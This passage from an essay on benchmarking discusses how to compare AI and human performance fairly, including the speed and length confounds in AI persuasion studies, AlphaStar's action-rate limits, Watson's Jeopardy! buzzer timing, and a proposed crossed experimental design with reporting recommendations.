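Canaan and colleagues explain that people usually call a contest unfair if something that shouldn't affect the result favours one side. Giving stronger weightlifters better chess pieces would be unfair because strength should decide a weightlifting contest, not a chess game. By this standard, an AI's speed is an unfair advantage only if it is irrelevant to the job. Speed is often relevant, since a patient waiting for advice benefits from a quick and thorough reply. Throttling the AI in such a comparison would mean testing a system that nobody would choose to deploy. Canaan and colleagues note that taking many actions per minute can look unfair in a game but be extremely desirable in real-world work that requires it.

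The objection that volume is a crude substitute for real skill is related to the assumption that an AI isn't really competent if it solves a problem differently from people, which Millière and Rathkopf (2024) call *mechanistic chauvinism* in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. They argue that competence depends on whether the method is general. A program can add if it has learned a general method, even one no human would use, but not if it has only memorised a table of sums. Likewise, an AI that persuades by supplying many relevant facts has a real ability if this works on new topics and new people. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first two experiments, the AI had a significant lead in 45 of 49 participant groups defined by characteristics such as age and politics.

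### The case for removing them

Someone who concludes that an AI reasons better is also predicting that it will do better where speed doesn't help, such as in a spoken debate or a decision that can wait a week. A lead that comes from writing more doesn't support that prediction. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, adds that we already know computers are faster than people, so it is more interesting to learn whether they make better decisions.

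Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, approaches this question by distinguishing *competence*, what a system knows, from *performance*, what it does when tested. Performance doesn't always reflect competence. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity because their motor control is poor, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, which shows that they do know something about it.

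Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language. Nim learned some words but not grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees really lack the capacity for language.

Firestone recommends three ways to compare people and machines more fairly: give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or adapt the task to each side. If the difference in performance then disappears, the limits probably caused it. Most of Firestone's examples are of machines failing where people succeed, but the reasoning also applies when the machine does better. Slow typing may hide a human debater's good arguments, just as a chimpanzee's vocal tract might have hidden an ability to learn language.

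Researchers can compensate for people's slow typing by throttling the AI or by giving people prepared text, but these are different tests. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. By that definition, throttling can hide some of the AI's competence, and prepared text can reveal more of the human debater's. Researchers studying argumentative skill should therefore try both methods. They should limit the words the AI sends but not the tokens it uses to think, since a tight token limit can also hide competence.

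A sensible rule is to match the budgets that will be equal in the setting where the result is meant to apply. A study meant to predict spoken debates should equalise words per minute, but one meant to predict text campaigns shouldn't. A claim about skill in general covers many settings, so it needs results at several budgets.

### AlphaStar and the trouble with averages

Game researchers faced this problem years before persuasion researchers did. In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professional StarCraft II players, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. StarCraft II players build bases and command armies in real time, so acting quickly is a large advantage. They measure speed in *actions per minute* (APM).

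DeepMind limited AlphaStar to an average of 600 actions per minute over any five seconds and 300 over any full minute. The first limit allowed 50 actions in five seconds, and the program could save them for when they mattered most.

Korzekwa found that in the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute (APM) to MaNa's 270, and its fastest five seconds reached 495 APM to MaNa's 615. But MaNa's fastest actions came early in the game and mostly consisted of switching back and forth between workers and a building without giving any orders. AlphaStar's fastest actions came in battle, where it gave precise commands to individual units.

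Korzekwa examined 15 games between professionals to find out how fast people can act in battle. Their combat peaks were usually between 200 and 350 actions per minute (APM), and none was clearly above about 450. Against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged more than 400 APM over five seconds of combat on 14 occasions, and more than 500 on six of those, with no misplaced clicks. Korzekwa concludes that AlphaStar probably won through speed, but is cautious because it was often hard to tell which of a player's actions belonged to a battle.

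A limit on the average gives idle and decisive seconds equal weight, so an AI can stay within it while concentrating its output in the decisive ones. Persuasion studies that match only average message length have the same loophole. An AI could write 20 words during small talk and 150 when the other person begins to doubt their position, and still average about 50.

DeepMind changed the rules before AlphaStar played the public online in July 2019. Blizzard, the game's publisher, announced that the new limits, including the one on peak speed, were stricter than in the earlier matches. DeepMind worked on them with TLO, one of the professionals AlphaStar had beaten (DeepMind, 2019). Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that AlphaStar could now take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, not counting duplicates.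 It also had to move a camera around the map, as people do, whereas in the ten games it won it could see everything that wasn't hidden from its side.

Under these rules, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players, so it didn't need its earlier bursts of speed to reach that level. But its opponents came from the game's public matchmaking system, so the result doesn't show whether AlphaStar would have beaten MaNa again.

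MaNa did win one game, in January 2019, against a version of AlphaStar that had to use the in-game camera. That version also had only half the training of the ones that beat MaNa, so we can't attribute its loss to the camera alone. The same problem applies to the throttled persuader, because the researchers changed the length and speed of its output together.

Vinyals and colleagues also tested agents under tighter and looser speed limits, using a simplified version of their training. Tighter limits made the agents weaker, as expected, but so did looser ones, perhaps because the agents spent their training perfecting fast manoeuvres instead of learning varied strategies. Removing an AI's limits therefore does not always make it stronger. These agents could adapt to their limits during training, whereas the throttled persuaders were already trained and had to follow new instructions.

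### Watson's buzzer

In February 2011, IBM's computer Watson beat two champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Contestants see a clue while the host reads it aloud, and may buzz in only when the host has finished. Anyone who buzzes early is locked out for a fraction of a second (dreeves, 2011, *Humanity Lost on Jeopardy!*).

Watson received each clue as text when it appeared on the screen, according to IEEE Spectrum. When a light showed that the buzzers were open, Watson got an electronic signal and pressed its buzzer with a robotic finger. IBM considered this fair, since Watson had to press a physical button like everyone else. But the human players had to notice the light or guess when the host would stop speaking.

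A practice match in January shows how much this could matter. Nobody gave a wrong answer to any of the 15 clues, The New Republic reports, so whoever buzzed first won the points. All three players might have known every answer, yet Watson finished with $4,400, Jennings with $3,400 and Rutter with $1,200, according to Inside Science.

Suppose Watson and one champion each know 90% of the answers, independently of each other, and buzz only when they know. If Watson buzzes first 80% of the time when both know the answer, it answers 74% of the clues and the champion answers 25%, a nearly threefold difference even though both know the same share of the answers.

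The buzzer rule may also have helped Watson by letting it do much of its computing while the host read the clue. IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion* puts Watson's computing time at about three seconds per clue. If the buzzers had opened as soon as the clue appeared, people might have buzzed first on more of the easy clues.

In the show's last round, Final Jeopardy!, contestants don't race to buzz in and have plenty of time to answer. Watson wrongly answered "Toronto" in this round of the first match, in a category about American cities, but one clue can't show who knew more. The producers could have found out by having all three contestants write down an answer to every clue before the buzzers opened. Counting the correct written answers would measure knowledge separately from skill at *Jeopardy!*, which the scores would still measure.

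### Separating length from speed

Researchers could separate the effects of length and speed on persuasion with a *crossed design*, which tests every combination of the two. Replies would be short (about 50 words) or long (about 300) and arrive after 30 or 95 seconds. With AI and human persuaders in each combination, the study would have eight groups. The two lengths and the longer delay are close to those of the debaters and the unrestricted AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

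Nobody can type 300 words in 30 seconds, so the human persuaders would need prepared text. Before the study, they would write passages on each issue without help from AI, covering the main arguments and the most likely objections. Each passage would have a short and a long version. During a conversation, the persuader would search these passages, choose one and adjust it if there was time. The researchers would first run a small trial to check that 30 seconds was enough.

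Several details would keep the comparison clean:

- Every persuader would have to finish a reply within 30 seconds. In the slow groups, the software would then hold it for another 65, so nobody could use the delay to write something better.
- Every conversation would have six exchanges. Otherwise, one side could say more in total by keeping people talking longer.
- The AI would have separate prompts for short and long replies, each tested beforehand, and the people would practise at both lengths.
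- Each human persuader would work in all four human groups, so differences in talent couldn't affect the comparison between them.

Suppose the study produced these effects on a 100-point attitude scale.

| Replies | AI | People | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and slow | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Short and fast | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Long and slow | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Long and fast | 14 | 13 | 1 |

If the AI wrote long, fast replies and people wrote short, slow ones, as they usually do, the AI would lead by 14 − 8 = 6 points. The table splits this lead into four parts. Starting from short, slow replies, greater length adds 2 points and greater speed adds 1. Doing both adds 5, which is 2 more than the sum of the separate gains. This extra gain is the *interaction*:

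(long, fast) − (long, slow) − (short, fast) + (short, slow) = 14 − 11 − 10 + 9 = 2

The last point of the AI's lead is what remains when length and speed are equal.

A throttling experiment would compare only the AI's 14 points with its 9, so it would show that length and speed together add 5 points but not how much each contributes. Even in the full table, length has no single effect, since extra length adds 2 points to slow replies and 4 to fast ones. The researchers should therefore report the interaction separately from the effects of length and speed.

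The remaining point could come from better arguments or from replies that fit the conversation more closely, since the AI writes each reply from scratch and the people mostly reuse passages. An additional group in which the AI must choose from passages the people wrote could test this. If the AI's lead disappeared, its advantage would probably come from how it writes rather than how it chooses arguments.

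The results might be less tidy. Suppose the people's effects were 8, 8, 9 and 9, in the same order as the table. The AI's lead would then grow from 1 point with short, slow replies to 5 points with long, fast ones, which would mean that the AI makes better use of the extra words and speed than people do. No single number could then separate skill from volume, because part of the skill would be using the volume well.

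The study should also include an AI that replies instantly and people who type normally. These two groups would show what happens when each side works in its usual way, which the eight matched groups can't do.

Such a study would be large but not impossible. If attitudes vary with a standard deviation of 20 points after accounting for people's starting views, about 1,570 conversations per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point interaction, averaged over AI and human persuaders. The same sample could detect a 1-point AI lead averaged over the four combinations. The eight groups would need about 12,500 conversations in total, fewer than the 18,978 that Hackenburg and colleagues collected. But half of these conversations would need a human persuader, about six times as many as the elite debaters held in the first experiment. The study would actually need somewhat more conversations,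 because those with the same persuader tend to have similar results.

### What to report

Researchers who can't run a crossed design can still report enough for readers to judge which question their study answers. Besides the details of pay, time and tools that a good human baseline already needs, they should publish the following.

1. *Intended and actual budgets on each side.* Hackenburg and colleagues set the throttled AI's target at 51 words a message, but it wrote 55. The coached debaters wrote 59 words and took 110 seconds, compared with the AI's 92. These gaps are small, but readers can only know that because the researchers measured them.

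2. *Totals and peaks as well as averages.* Totals matter because one side may have more exchanges than the other. AlphaStar's case shows why peaks matter, and researchers should also report when they occur.

3. *Score curves.* Even two or three budgets per side would help. If researchers can test people at only one, they can at least vary the AI's.

4. *What each side knew about its limits.* A persuader who knows that only six replies are allowed may open with the best argument. Instructions and practice matter too. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people outscored language models on complicated sentences after receiving training and feedback that the models didn't get. When another researcher gave models a few examples in the prompt, they did as well as people or better.

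5. *Budgets that the study left unequal.* These usually include preparation, thinking tokens and rest. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes that an algorithm can repeat a task many times without tiring, so researchers should say how long people worked and in what order they did the tasks.
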